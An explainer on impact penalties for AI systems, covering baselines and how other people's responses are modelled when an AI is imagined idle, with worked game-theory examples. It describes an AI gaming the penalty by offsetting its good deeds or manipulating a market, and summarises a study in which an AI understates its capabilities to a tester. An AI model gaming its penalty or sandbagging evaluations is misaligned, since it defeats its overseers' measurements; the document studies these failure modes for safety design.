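# Holding other agents fixed or letting them re-optimise when measuring an AI's impact

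## What does an impact penalty compare, and where do other people come in?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI's reward in proportion to how far the AI changes the world from a baseline. The baseline is an imagined world, usually one in which the AI does nothing. The penalty is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes that nobody asked for and that the reward doesn't cover. Most work on the idea is in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Since the penalty compares two worlds and other people usually live in both, anyone who computes it has to decide what those people do in the imagined one.

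### The penalty and its baseline

A designer building a robot to fetch groceries can foresee most of what matters for that task, but will find it much harder to list everything the robot should leave alone on the way. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) connects this difficulty with the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state what stays the same when something changes. People have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so the usual workaround is to penalise large changes of any kind, as a coarse substitute for the missing list.

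Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the AI this total at every step:

total reward = r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the resulting state, b is the baseline state at the same moment, and β is a weight the designer picks. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between s′ and b as a single number. It could, for instance, compare how much value the AI could still get from each state for a range of goals.

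Their two motivating cases are a vase that stands in the AI's shortest path and an omelette that requires broken eggs. Suppose β is 2, and a broken vase and a few broken eggs each count as a distance of 3, so the AI loses 6 points for either. If walking through the vase saves time worth one point, the AI goes around it. If the omelette is worth 20 points, the AI breaks the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would have ruled out the omelette however many points it was worth.

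The penalty's weight, β, is hard to choose. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that with a high weight the AI does nothing and with a low one it may still do harm. They consider starting high and lowering the weight until the AI does its job, which works only if there is a range of weights in between where the AI is both safe and useful. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar failure to that of a high weight in a training experiment with a penalty and no reward for the outcome. Task success fell to zero in every run, though the penalty there falls on checkable violations rather than on distance from a baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still uses the basic subtraction, applying it to current language-model agents, with a cautious default such as doing nothing as the baseline and a weight that rises after each bad outcome.

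The remaining term is b, the baseline. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the AI began work. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the world differs from its starting state, and the AI is penalised for the difference even though it didn't cause it. The AI can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

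The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the AI had done nothing since the start. The customer eats in both worlds, so the AI incurs no penalty for the meal. In another example, the AI is rewarded for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the AI keeps incurring a penalty for the difference. After collecting its reward, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

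The stepwise inaction baseline is the world in which the AI acted as it did until now but does nothing in place of its latest action. A vase that the AI has already rescued is off the conveyor belt in both this world and the actual one, so the AI gains nothing by putting it back. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, in a house where the wind may then knock over a vase. When the door opens, the two worlds differ only in the open door, because the vase has not yet broken. To catch the delayed damage, designers run both worlds forward with the AI idle and count the vase that breaks in only one of them. The robot is penalised for that breakage once, when it opens the door. By the next step the open door is part of the baseline, so closing it does not cancel the penalty.

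A baseline need not be a good outcome. Lindner and colleagues observe that if an AI is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the baseline across the side-effects literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a value against which to judge performance.

### Other people inside the transition rule

When we run the world forward with the AI idle, other people can affect the result. Somebody may walk past the open door and shut it, so both the vase's fate and the robot's penalty for opening the door depend on what that person does.

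Yet the formula has no symbol for the passer-by. Krakovna and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the present state and the AI's action. The transition rule covers the behaviour of everything other than the AI, so the model treats the customer eating the dish as the same kind of fact as the belt carrying it along.

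To see what this leaves out, take a household robot that sometimes empties the kitchen bin, and a housemate who sometimes does it too. The housemate has a policy, meaning a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, as distinct from the actions it happens to take. Hers is to empty a full bin nine times out of ten. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the exact recipe for folding such a person into the rule. With one other person, whose possible actions are h, it comes to this:

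T(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ π(h | s) · P(s′ | s, a, h)

P is the true rule, which depends on what both of them do. π(h | s) is the chance that the housemate's policy produces action h in state s. Summing over her possible actions gives T, a rule in which only the robot appears to act. If the bin is full one evening and the robot idles, the chance of an empty bin by bedtime is 0.9 under T, and the housemate's behaviour is included only through that probability.

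Garrido-Merchán shows that the reduction is exact as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed. With a fixed policy, the housemate in the rule can still react to what she sees. If the designer enlarges the state to include her memory, she can also react to the past, for example by giving up after the robot has ignored the bin three nights in a row. But the rule cannot represent a housemate whose policy depends on the robot's policy. Suppose she hears that the robot now looks after the bins, so she stops checking. On a night when the robot idles, the chance that she empties a full bin might fall from 0.9 to 0.2. The old rule then gives the wrong probability, even though the state and the robot's action are the same as before.

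Anyone who computes a penalty with a single fixed transition rule assumes, usually without saying so, that other people's policies do not change when the AI's policy does. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that deployment routinely breaks this assumption. The laws of physics do not change, but people, institutions and other algorithms observe what a deployed system does and adapt to it, so the transition rule the system faces shifts with its policy. When an employer introduces screening software, for example, applicants may adjust their résumés and recruiters may recalibrate their criteria. Specialists in multi-agent learning already know about this dependence. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that each agent's transition rule depends on the policies of the others, and gives as one option that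 an agent treat the other agents as unmodelled noise.

The Alignment Forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* uses "clinginess" to describe how an AI that is penalised for changes, whoever causes them, tries to stop other people from changing anything. The post attributes this partly to modelling agents only as objects in the world. It instead uses a stochastic game, a model in which the human and the AI each have a policy and the next state depends on both their actions.

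### What an equilibrium holds fixed

Once the housemate has a policy of her own, we can ask whether it is what game theory calls a best response, a policy that does at least as well for an agent as any other, given what the other agents do. Suppose the bin is full and the robot acts first, before the housemate comes home. An empty bin is worth 3 points to each of them, and whoever empties it loses 1 point. If the robot has idled, the housemate gets 2 points by emptying the bin and 0 by leaving it, so her best response is to empty it.

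A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Suppose the robot's policy is to idle and the housemate's is to empty the bin whenever she finds it full. The robot earns 3. If it emptied the bin itself while the housemate kept her policy, it would earn 2, so it has no reason to switch. The housemate has no reason to switch either, so these policies form a Nash equilibrium.

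During that test the housemate's policy stayed the same, but her action changed because she came home to an empty bin and had nothing to do. The test was a Nash deviation, in which one agent changes its policy while the other agents keep theirs and take whatever actions those policies produce in the new circumstances. Holding her action fixed would mean imagining that she emptied an empty bin.

A Nash equilibrium doesn't require policies to be optimal in situations that never arise. Suppose the housemate threatens to leave the bin full if the robot does. The robot then does best by emptying the bin, which earns it 2 points instead of 0, and the housemate gets 3 points without doing any work. Neither gains by changing policy alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, but only because the robot never leaves the bin full. If it did, the housemate would do better to empty the bin herself. A subgame-perfect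 equilibrium excludes such threats because its policies must remain best responses after every possible move, including unexpected ones.

This matters for an impact penalty because, when the AI acts, the world in which it idles is a situation that never arises. Under the spiteful policy, the bin is full if the robot idles, so the robot's work has made a difference. Under a sensible policy, the housemate would have emptied the bin herself, so by bedtime the robot's work has made no difference to it. A designer who knows only that everyone is playing a Nash equilibrium does not know which of these kitchens to compare with.

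Subgame perfection guarantees only that a housemate who finds a full bin on Monday will deal with it sensibly. Her plans still assume that the robot will follow its usual policy from Tuesday on. The definition doesn't require her to conclude that the robot has stopped for good, which is what the initial inaction baseline describes.

In Stackelberg reasoning, one agent commits to a policy first and the others best-respond to it. If the robot's owner announces that the robot will leave the bins alone all month, the housemate can draw up a rota before the first bag is full. Commitment can have a large effect. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the leader has an option that beats its alternative whatever the follower does, and in the ordinary equilibrium the leader plays it and earns 2. If the leader instead openly commits to an even chance of either option, the follower becomes indifferent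 between its original reply and one that is better for the leader. By convention, the follower then chooses the reply that favours the leader, who earns 3.5 on average. A commitment can affect the follower's plans only if the follower can see it before making them.

Designers have tended to picture the idle world more casually. In a comment under *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, one participant describes the usual image as one where "people shrugged and went about their lives, forgetting about AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and thinks it far more likely that people would decide the design had failed and try another. "Idle" is also ambiguous. Lindner and colleagues distinguish an AI that was never deployed from one that is present and does nothing, because its mere presence can influence what happens around it. People in the idle world might repeat the actions they took,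 keep to their policies, choose new policies once they notice the AI is idle, or have chosen their policies from the start expecting the AI to be idle. The measured impact can differ in each case, so anyone measuring it must first decide what everyone else does when the AI does nothing, because the formula doesn't specify this.

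## What exactly is held fixed when the AI is imagined idle?

Suppose an AI drives the snowplough on a country road. It snows overnight, the AI ploughs before eight, and the road is fully passable. A neighbour who also needs the road sees that it is clear and stays at home. To measure the AI's impact on the road, we compare this morning with one on which the plough never left its shed, so we have to specify what the neighbour would have done then.

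Let π_A be the AI's actual policy, π₀ the idle policy and π_H the neighbour's actual policy. Let Y(x, y) be the outcome, here the percentage of the road that is passable, when the AI follows x and the neighbour follows y. Then

impact = | Y(π_A, π_H) − Y(π₀, ?) |

The first term is 100. The question mark stands for the neighbour's behaviour in the idle world, which we could reasonably specify in at least four ways.

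### Four idle worlds

In the fixed-action counterfactual, everyone else repeats the actions a_H that they actually took. The neighbour stayed at home, so she stays at home again, and the road remains full of snow. It is 0% passable, and the AI's impact is 100.

In the fixed-policy counterfactual, her rule stays fixed but her actions can change. Her usual rule is to shovel any snow that nobody has cleared. Under that rule she stayed indoors on the actual morning, but when the AI idles she goes out and makes the road 40% passable, so the impact is 60.

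If she re-optimises after the fact, she follows her old policy until she notices the AI isn't coming, then chooses the best policy still open to her. It is too late to buy a plough, but she can rent one that morning. The road is 70% passable, so the impact is 30.

If she re-optimises in advance, she knows from autumn that the AI will idle all winter, so she buys a plough in October. The road is then 90% passable, and the AI's impact is 10.

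In the table, BR(π₀) is a best response to the idle policy, and BRₜ(π₀) is the best response still possible at time t, when she notices.

| Counterfactual | Replaces the question mark | What the neighbour does | Road passable | Measured impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | a_H | Stays at home | 0% | 100 |
| Fixed policies | π_H | Shovels | 40% | 60 |
| Re-optimising after the fact | π_H until t, then BRₜ(π₀) | Rents a plough | 70% | 30 |
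| Re-optimising in advance | BR(π₀) | Uses the plough she bought | 90% | 10 |

The AI did the same work in every row. The impact shrinks down the table because the neighbour wants the road clear and each row gives her better means of clearing it. If she preferred it blocked, the order could be different. Even the last row keeps her wishes, her budget and the weather the same as in the actual world.

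The counterfactual determines how other people respond to the AI idling. This is a separate choice from the baseline, which determines when the AI starts idling, but some combinations fit badly. For example, under the stepwise inaction baseline, the AI works normally until its latest action. If the counterfactual also assumes that a neighbour has known since autumn that the AI would idle, that knowledge conflicts with the neighbour having seen it plough all winter.

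### Altering the game before or after solving it

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) formalises the difference between a change that surprises people and one they can plan for. Its models, called causal games, are diagrams with three kinds of variable: chance variables, such as the snowfall; decision variables, for what each agent does; and utility variables, for the agents' payoffs. Arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when making it. The neighbour can see the road, so an arrow runs from the AI's ploughing to her decision.

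Every variable also has a mechanism variable, which contains the rule that produces its value. For the snowfall, this is a set of probabilities. For the neighbour's decision, it is her decision rule, which is her whole policy if she makes only one decision. Arrows can also run between mechanisms, because people take other people's rules into account when choosing their own. The neighbour can manage without her own plough because the AI's rule is to clear the road. Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another, but Hammond and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in games.

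For each decision, the modeller then specifies a rationality relation, which lists the decision rules an agent might choose given the other mechanisms that matter to that agent. It can list several rules, because an agent may be indifferent between them. If the relation is "choose a best response" and each agent makes one decision, the combinations of rules that satisfy every agent's relation are exactly the Nash equilibria. A stricter relation can exclude non-credible threats, and a looser one can describe agents who accept anything close enough to the best.

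We can now make the AI idle at two points. A post-policy intervention overrides the AI's decision after everyone has chosen a policy. The neighbour keeps her rule, finds snow and shovels, which gives the fixed-policy figure of 40%. A pre-policy intervention overrides the AI's mechanism, which changes the input to the neighbour's rationality relation. She may then choose a different rule, which gives the 90% figure for re-optimising in advance.

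Hammond and colleagues summarise the difference as whether we intervene after or before solving the game, which means finding its equilibria. For a post-policy intervention, we first find the equilibrium in which the AI ploughs, then replace its ploughing with idling and see what happens that morning. For a pre-policy intervention, we first set the AI's rule to idling, then work out which policy the neighbour would choose and see what happens that morning.

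"Pre" and "post" refer to what people know when they choose, not to calendar dates. If the AI's operator decides in October to keep the plough in its shed and tells nobody, that is still a post-policy intervention. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains the distinction through repeated play. A mouse repeatedly starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. If an experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left in every round, the mouse can learn to go left, as with a pre-policy intervention. If the experimenter moves it in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse still heads right. In the same way, people can learn to adjust to a plough that stays in its shed all winter, but not to one that breaks down one morning.

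We can also express the fixed-action counterfactual as a post-policy intervention on two decisions. It sets the AI's decision to idling and the neighbour's to staying at home, and removes the arrow that represents her reaction to the road.

Some things on the road can't re-optimise. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent, roughly, only if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A thermostat doesn't qualify by itself, because it would follow the same rule if someone swapped the heater for a cooler. Its designers, however, would have built it differently had they known about the swap. Most trained reinforcement-learning policies don't qualify by themselves either, because they adapt only if someone retrains them. If the "neighbour" were another company's ploughing robot with a frozen policy, advance notice wouldn't change its behaviour, unless we also counted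 the company that trains it.

### Fixing a policy in hindsight

An impact penalty often depends on a counterfactual judged in hindsight, such as how a road the AI ploughed would look had the AI idled. Hammond and colleagues compute such counterfactuals in three steps. They use the observations to update their beliefs about hidden factors, apply the intervention, and compute the result in the altered model. If half a metre of snow fell last night, the same half-metre falls in the world where the AI idled.

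Random choices complicate this. Suppose the neighbour shovels on only four out of five mornings when the snow is uncleared, and goes out to spread grit on half the mornings when it has been cleared. Today we saw her gritting. If both habits depend on how her back feels, then being fit enough to grit may mean she would certainly have shovelled, and the road would have been 40% passable if the AI had been idle. When a modeller doesn't know of such a link, Hammond and colleagues propose treating an agent's random choices in different situations as independent. Her gritting is then no evidence about whether she would have shovelled, and the road would have been on average 0.8 × 40 = 32% passable. The measured impact is 60 if her back explains both habits and 68 if the choices are independent, although her policy is the same in both calculations.

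With a pre-policy intervention, we must also decide whose policies to recompute. Suppose two brothers on the other side of the hill have agreed that the elder will grit their lane. It could just as well have been the younger, and neither cares what the AI does. If we recompute everyone's policy, the younger brother may be gritting in the idle world, and the penalty would then count the swap as part of the AI's impact. We can instead keep every policy that the change cannot affect. Hammond and colleagues mostly recompute everything, for simplicity, and give an algorithm for the alternative in an appendix. The problem doesn't arise with a post-policy intervention, because all the policies stay in place.

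### When the equilibrium doesn't settle the reply

A fixed policy gives a definite answer only if we know what it prescribes in a situation that never came up. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market. A worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system can detect whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is hard-working. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm's payoff is 3 for hiring a hard worker, -2 for hiring a lazy one, -1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

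If both sides play best responses, the market can settle in three ways:

- Nobody goes to university. The firm hires applicants without a degree, and would hire a graduate with some probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The worker expects 5.
- Lazy workers stay away and hard workers go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and four-fifths of the others. The worker expects 4.
- Everybody goes. The firm hires graduates, and would hire anyone else with a probability of at most 3/5. The worker expects 7/2.

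Now suppose somebody forces the worker to attend university after both sides have set their policies, and the firm doesn't know. Attendance lowers the worker's payoff by 3/2 on average. In equilibria where the worker sometimes attends anyway, the firm hires graduates, so the worker gets 5 − 3/2 = 7/2 on average. But in equilibria where the worker never attends, the firm never sees a graduate, so any policy it has for graduates is consistent with equilibrium. If that policy is to reject them, the worker gets −3/2 on average.

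Hammond and colleagues report two values for the worker's payoff, −3/2 and 7/2. These are the ends of a range, because the worker gets 5q − 3/2 if the firm hires graduates with probability q, and q can take any value from 0 to 1. The worker gets 5 when nobody goes to university. If we measure the impact of forced attendance by the change in the worker's payoff, it can therefore be anywhere between 1.5 and 6.5. More data on how the market normally works wouldn't narrow this range, since no graduate ever applies.

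Requiring subgame perfection doesn't narrow it either. The firm cannot tell hard workers from lazy ones, so its decision doesn't begin a smaller game that we could solve separately. Rejecting an unexpected graduate also isn't obviously foolish. With these payoffs, rejection is better whenever the chance that the graduate is hard-working is below one in three, and the equilibrium doesn't determine what the firm should believe about that chance, because nobody graduates in equilibrium.

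The picture changes if the firm learns, before choosing its policy, that every worker will attend. The calculation that follows is not Hammond and colleagues' own, though it uses their payoffs. Since everyone has a degree, half of all graduates are hard-working, and the firm compares

hiring: ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5
rejecting: ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −0.5

The firm hires, the worker gets 7/2, and the rest of the range is no longer possible. Rejecting graduates was a possible policy only while the firm expected never to meet one.

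Hammond and colleagues work through an announced lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. The firm then learns nothing about a worker from a degree and hires everybody, which gives the worker an expected payoff of 17/4. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery and the game's payoffs stay the same, the worker's expected payoff can be anywhere from 7/4 to 17/4.

Advance notice doesn't always leave a single answer, however. Hammond and colleagues also model a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. They treat the ban as a pre-policy intervention because insurers would know about it before setting their prices. In their simplified market of two firms, new customers pay £206 and existing ones £244 before the ban. Afterwards, one firm charges everybody £288 and the other £250. The £38 gap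 equals the cost of switching, so the more expensive firm's more active customers are indifferent between staying and leaving, and either none of the market switches or 43.2% does.

The regulator had expected customers to gain overall, but in the model their average benefit falls from £52 to about £23. Switching is costly and 28% of customers never do it, so both firms earn more by charging everyone a high price than by cutting prices to win customers from each other. A model that held the firms' pricing fixed could not have shown this.

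When several equilibria are possible, Hammond and colleagues report a set of answers, bounds on that set, or an average over it. For the insurance market, they give each possible outcome equal weight and find that switching falls from 36% to 21.6%. An impact penalty subtracts a single number from the reward, so its designer would have to choose, for example, the average or the worst case.

### When only some people know

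In the cases so far, either everybody learns of the change in time or nobody does. On a real road, the council may know that the AI will idle while the neighbour does not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets each agent see any subset of the changes. It builds all changes from four basic operations: setting a variable, setting a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. The paper proves that a modeller can always arrange these operations in ordered batches, P₀, P₁ and so on up to Pₘ, so that each agent sees the game as it is after one of the batches. If two agents see unrelated changes, a later batch can undo what only one of them sees before adding what only the other sees.

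Their algorithm then goes through the batches in order:

1. Sort the agents into groups A₀ to Aₘ, according to the last batch each of them sees before choosing a policy.
2. Apply P₀, solve the resulting game, and fix the policies of the agents in A₀.
3. Apply P₁, solve the game again with those policies fixed, and fix the policies of the agents in A₁. Continue in this way to the last batch.
4. Compute the outcome from the final game and the policies fixed along the way.

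The printed pseudocode solves the game before applying each batch, but the text and the worked examples follow the order given here. An intervention is purely post-policy for an agent who sees none of the changes and purely pre-policy for an agent who sees all of them. When a game has several equilibria, the algorithm picks one at random, so a single run on the job-market game would return one number rather than the range.

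Mishra and colleagues don't discuss people who re-optimise after the fact, but their method can handle them if we treat the neighbour as two agents with the same goals. The autumn neighbour decides whether to buy a plough, and the morning neighbour decides whether to shovel or rent one. Let P₀ be empty and let P₁ set the AI's policy to idling. The autumn neighbour chooses after P₀, expects the AI to plough, and buys nothing. The morning neighbour chooses after P₁, knows that the AI is idle, and rents a plough, so the road is 70% passable. If we move the idling into P₀, the autumn neighbour buys a plough and the road is 90% passable. If both choose before the idling, the morning neighbour keeps her shovelling rule and the road is back to 40% passable.

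Telling only some people can also make the combined outcome worse. Mishra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners get a year each if both stay silent and two years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Normally both confess, for a total of four years. Suppose the authorities decide to free both prisoners if both stay silent, but tell only one of them, Alice. Silence becomes a reasonable choice for her, but the other prisoner, Bob, still confesses. If Alice is equally likely to stay silent or confess, the expected total rises to four and a half years.

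### What people believe about the change

Someone can notice a change and misunderstand it. A neighbour who sees the plough in its shed at eight may think the AI is late and wait for it, or think it has broken down for the winter and go shopping for a plough. Hammond and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that all agents know the true parameters of the game. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop this assumption. They allow agents to disagree about which game they are playing, and about what the others believe. (A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is the kind of diagram that causal games extend.)

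Foxabbott and colleagues' running example is a human who tests whether an AI reports its capabilities honestly. The human can see how capable the AI is and will deploy it only if its report is true. But the AI believes that the test is for dangerous capabilities and that the human knows only what it reports. It therefore understates its abilities when they are high, and the human refuses to deploy it. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either the real game or the game the AI believes it is in. For such cases, Foxabbott and colleagues propose a different way to predict behaviour. They assume that each agent reasons about what the others think only to a limited depth, and they work out best responses from the deepest level upwards. In the snowy road example, we would start with what the neighbour thinks the council expects of her, then work out what she does.

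Agents can also adapt to a change that nobody has announced to them. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give extra guidance to one agent in a team and let the others adapt to it as they learn. They do this to steer the whole team to a preferred equilibrium when several are possible, and they test the method in simulated environments and in the card game Hanabi. An idle AI could affect the people around it in a similar way, as they find the field unploughed each morning and learn from it.

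When there are several other people, re-optimising also means adapting to each other. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, define every intervention as an edit to the game followed by a fresh calculation of its equilibrium. In the linear case, a matrix B records how strongly each agent's action responds to the others', and Γ records the direct effect of the change. The total effect on their actions is

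(I − B)⁻¹ Γ

Suppose that, with the AI idle, each of two neighbours would shovel for six extra hours if the other did no extra shovelling, but would cut back by half an hour for every extra hour the other put in. Each would then shovel for four extra hours, since 6 − ½ × 4 = 4. Together they would shovel for eight extra hours, whereas adding up their separate reactions would predict twelve.

Dadgostari and Nazemi also make the rule for choosing between equilibria an explicit part of the game. A modeller could use such a rule to reduce the job-market range to one number, but the number would depend on the rule. It would be 7/2 if the rule selects an equilibrium where the firm would hire an unexpected graduate, and −3/2 if it selects one where the firm would not.

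An intervention can also change the list of players, which distinguishes an AI that is present but idle from one that was never deployed. Lindner and colleagues drew this distinction without using a game model. If the AI had never been deployed on the road, the council might still be running its own plough.

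## How much does the choice change the measured impact?

In the snowplough example, the measured impact fell from 100 to 10 as the neighbour became freer to respond. Those figures were based on guesses about what she could manage with a shovel or a plough. In a small market where a rival seller always does whatever earns it the most, we can derive the figures instead.

### A market with two sellers

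An AI and a rival both sell firewood in a village, and neither has any costs. If the AI sells q units and the rival sells b, each unit fetches

price = 1 − q − b

The rival's profit is b(1 − q − b), which peaks where 1 − q − 2b = 0. Its best response is therefore b = (1 − q)/2, and the actual price is also (1 − q)/2.

Now suppose the AI idles. If the rival repeats its action, it still sells (1 − q)/2, and the price is (1 + q)/2. If it re-optimises, it sells 1/2, and the price is 1/2. The AI's impact on the price is

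rival repeats its action: (1 + q)/2 − (1 − q)/2 = q
rival re-optimises: 1/2 − (1 − q)/2 = q/2

Holding the rival fixed doubles the measured impact, however much the AI sells. The AI's wood lowers the price, but it also leads the rival to sell less, which partly offsets the drop. Only the calculation that lets the rival re-optimise includes this offset.

Suppose the AI sells 1/3. The rival then sells 1/3 as well, and the price is 1/3. The table compares this with the two worlds in which the AI is idle.

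| Outcome | Actual world | Idle, rival repeats its action | Idle, rival re-optimises | Impact if the rival repeats | Impact if the rival re-optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Rival's profit | 4/36 | 8/36 | 9/36 | 4/36 | 5/36 |

If a designer caps the AI's impact on the price at 0.2, the AI may sell 0.2 units when the rival is held fixed and 0.4 when the rival can re-optimise. But letting the rival re-optimise is stricter if the penalty covers the rival's profit, because the measured harm rises from 4/36 to 5/36. Which convention is stricter therefore depends on the outcome being penalised.

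The fixed-policy counterfactual can give either set of figures, depending on whether the rival sees the AI's sales before choosing its own. If it does, its policy can be "sell half of what the AI leaves", so it sells 1/2 when the AI idles, just as if it had re-optimised. If both sellers choose at the same moment, the rival's policy is "sell 1/3", so with its policy fixed it repeats that action even when the AI idles.

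### Why the rival's loss can only grow

The rise in the rival's measured loss follows from a general rule. Let u(x, y) be one person's payoff when the AI follows policy x and that person follows policy y. In the actual world the AI follows π_A and the person follows π_H. In the idle world the AI follows π₀. The AI's benefit to this person is the actual payoff minus the idle payoff:

with the policy fixed: u(π_A, π_H) − u(π₀, π_H)
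after re-optimising: u(π_A, π_H) − max over y of u(π₀, y)

The first term is the same in both lines. In the second line, the person picks the best of all available policies, including the old policy π_H, so their payoff in the idle world is at least u(π₀, π_H). The second benefit is therefore at most as large as the first. When only one person responds, re-optimising can reduce the AI's measured benefit to that person or increase its measured harm, but it can't do the opposite.

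By the same argument, the impact measured when others re-optimise after the fact falls between the impact measured when they are held fixed and when they re-optimise with advance notice. Someone who notices late can still carry on as before, and someone with advance notice can do anything the late noticer can. The rule assumes that people choose well, but a neighbour who misreads why the plough is idle may choose badly.

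A fall in benefit doesn't always mean a fall in impact, since a penalty usually counts the size of a change but not its sign. Suppose an AI runs a shuttle bus that is worth 5 to a commuter. Driving would be worth only 4 to her because the shuttles clog the road, so she takes the bus. If the AI idles and she repeats her action, she waits at an empty stop and gets 0, so the AI's benefit to her is 5. If she re-optimises, she drives on a clear road and gets 6, so the AI makes her worse off by 1. Her payoff in the actual world is 5 in both calculations, but the AI's measured effect on her changes from a benefit to a small harm.

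How much re-optimising matters to the person who does it depends on how large the AI is. In the firewood market, the two measures of the rival's loss are

rival repeats its action: q(1 − q)/2
rival re-optimises: q(2 − q)/4

The two measured losses differ by q²/4, where q is the amount the AI sells. If the AI sells 0.1 units, the losses are 0.045 and 0.0475, which are nearly equal. A seller close to its best choice gains very little from a small adjustment. But the adjustment still moves the price in proportion to its size, so the two measures of price impact, 0.1 and 0.05, differ by a factor of two even for a small AI. A designer who protects only the responding person's own payoff can therefore be less careful about the convention than one who protects the price.

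### When re-optimising makes the AI look more important

The rule covers only the responder's own payoff. In the firewood market, letting the rival re-optimise shrank the measured impact on the price because the rival filled part of the gap the AI left. In other settings, people do less when the AI does less, which can make the measured impact larger.

Suppose an AI and a human partner share a project. Its output is worth 1 if both work, 0.3 if only the partner works, and nothing if the partner doesn't work. The partner receives the full value of the output, but working lowers their payoff by 0.4.

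When the AI works, the partner gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 from working too, so it works. If the AI idles and the partner works anyway, output is 0.3, and the AI's impact on output is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. But working alone would leave the partner with 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so a partner who re-optimises stops working. Output then falls to zero, and the AI's impact rises to 1.

The partner's own payoff still follows the rule. It is 0.6 in the actual world, −0.1 in the idle world with effort fixed, and 0 in the idle world after re-optimising. Letting the partner re-optimise lowers the AI's measured benefit to the partner from 0.7 to 0.6, while raising its measured impact on the output.

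Suppose an outcome depends on the total of what the AI and one other person do, and the other person adds r units for every unit the AI adds. The impact with the other person's response included is then 1 + r times the impact with that person held fixed (ignoring the sign). The rival seller has r = −1/2, so including the response halves the impact. A colleague who covers every shift the AI drops has r = −1, so the AI's impact on staffing falls to zero. If the AI's work encourages others to join in, r is positive, and holding them fixed understates the AI's impact.

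### Two people who respond to each other

Even the rule about a person's own payoff can fail when two people respond. For example, two fishers share a lake. If both keep to a quota, each earns 3. If both overfish, each earns 1. If only one overfishes, that fisher earns 4 and the other earns 0. An AI patrols the lake and charges a fine of 2 for overfishing.

With the AI on patrol, each fisher earns more by keeping to the quota, whatever the other does. If the other keeps to it, a fisher earns 3 by doing the same and 4 − 2 = 2 by overfishing. If the other overfishes, the fisher earns 0 by keeping to the quota and 1 − 2 = −1 by overfishing. Both therefore keep to it, and each earns 3. If the AI idles and neither fisher changes policy, each still earns 3, so the patrol seems to be worth nothing to them. But without the fines, each fisher earns more by overfishing, whatever the other does. If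 both re-optimise, they both overfish and earn 1 each, so the AI's measured benefit to each is 2 instead of 0.

The proof fails when both fishers re-optimise, because it compares two policies for one person while everything else in the idle world stays the same. If only one fisher re-optimises, the rule holds for that fisher, who earns 4 and so has lost 1 because of the patrol. If the second fisher re-optimises too, the first can no longer count on the second keeping to the quota. Each makes the best choice given what the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had reconsidered. A penalty that holds policies fixed would give this AI no reason to keep patrolling, but if it stopped, each fisher would be 2 points poorer once they adapted.

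### Using one convention for each world

The designer has to use the same convention on both sides of the comparison, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer of the firewood AI records that the rival sells 1/3 while the AI sells 1/3, calculates from this that the price would be 2/3 if the AI were idle, and stores that price as the baseline. This baseline holds the rival's sales fixed, but the actual price comes from the real market, where the rival is free to respond.

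If the AI now stops selling, the rival raises its sales to 1/2, and the price settles at 1/2. The stored baseline is still 2/3, so an AI that does nothing incurs a penalty for an impact of 1/6. For any amount q that the AI sells, the measured impact is

2/3 − (1 − q)/2 = 1/6 + q/2

With a cap of 0.2, the AI could sell only 1/15 of a unit, compared with 0.2 or 0.4 under the two consistent conventions. If it could also buy wood, buying 1/3 of a unit would raise the price to the stored 2/3 and reduce its measured impact to zero, so the penalty would reward the AI for interfering in the market.

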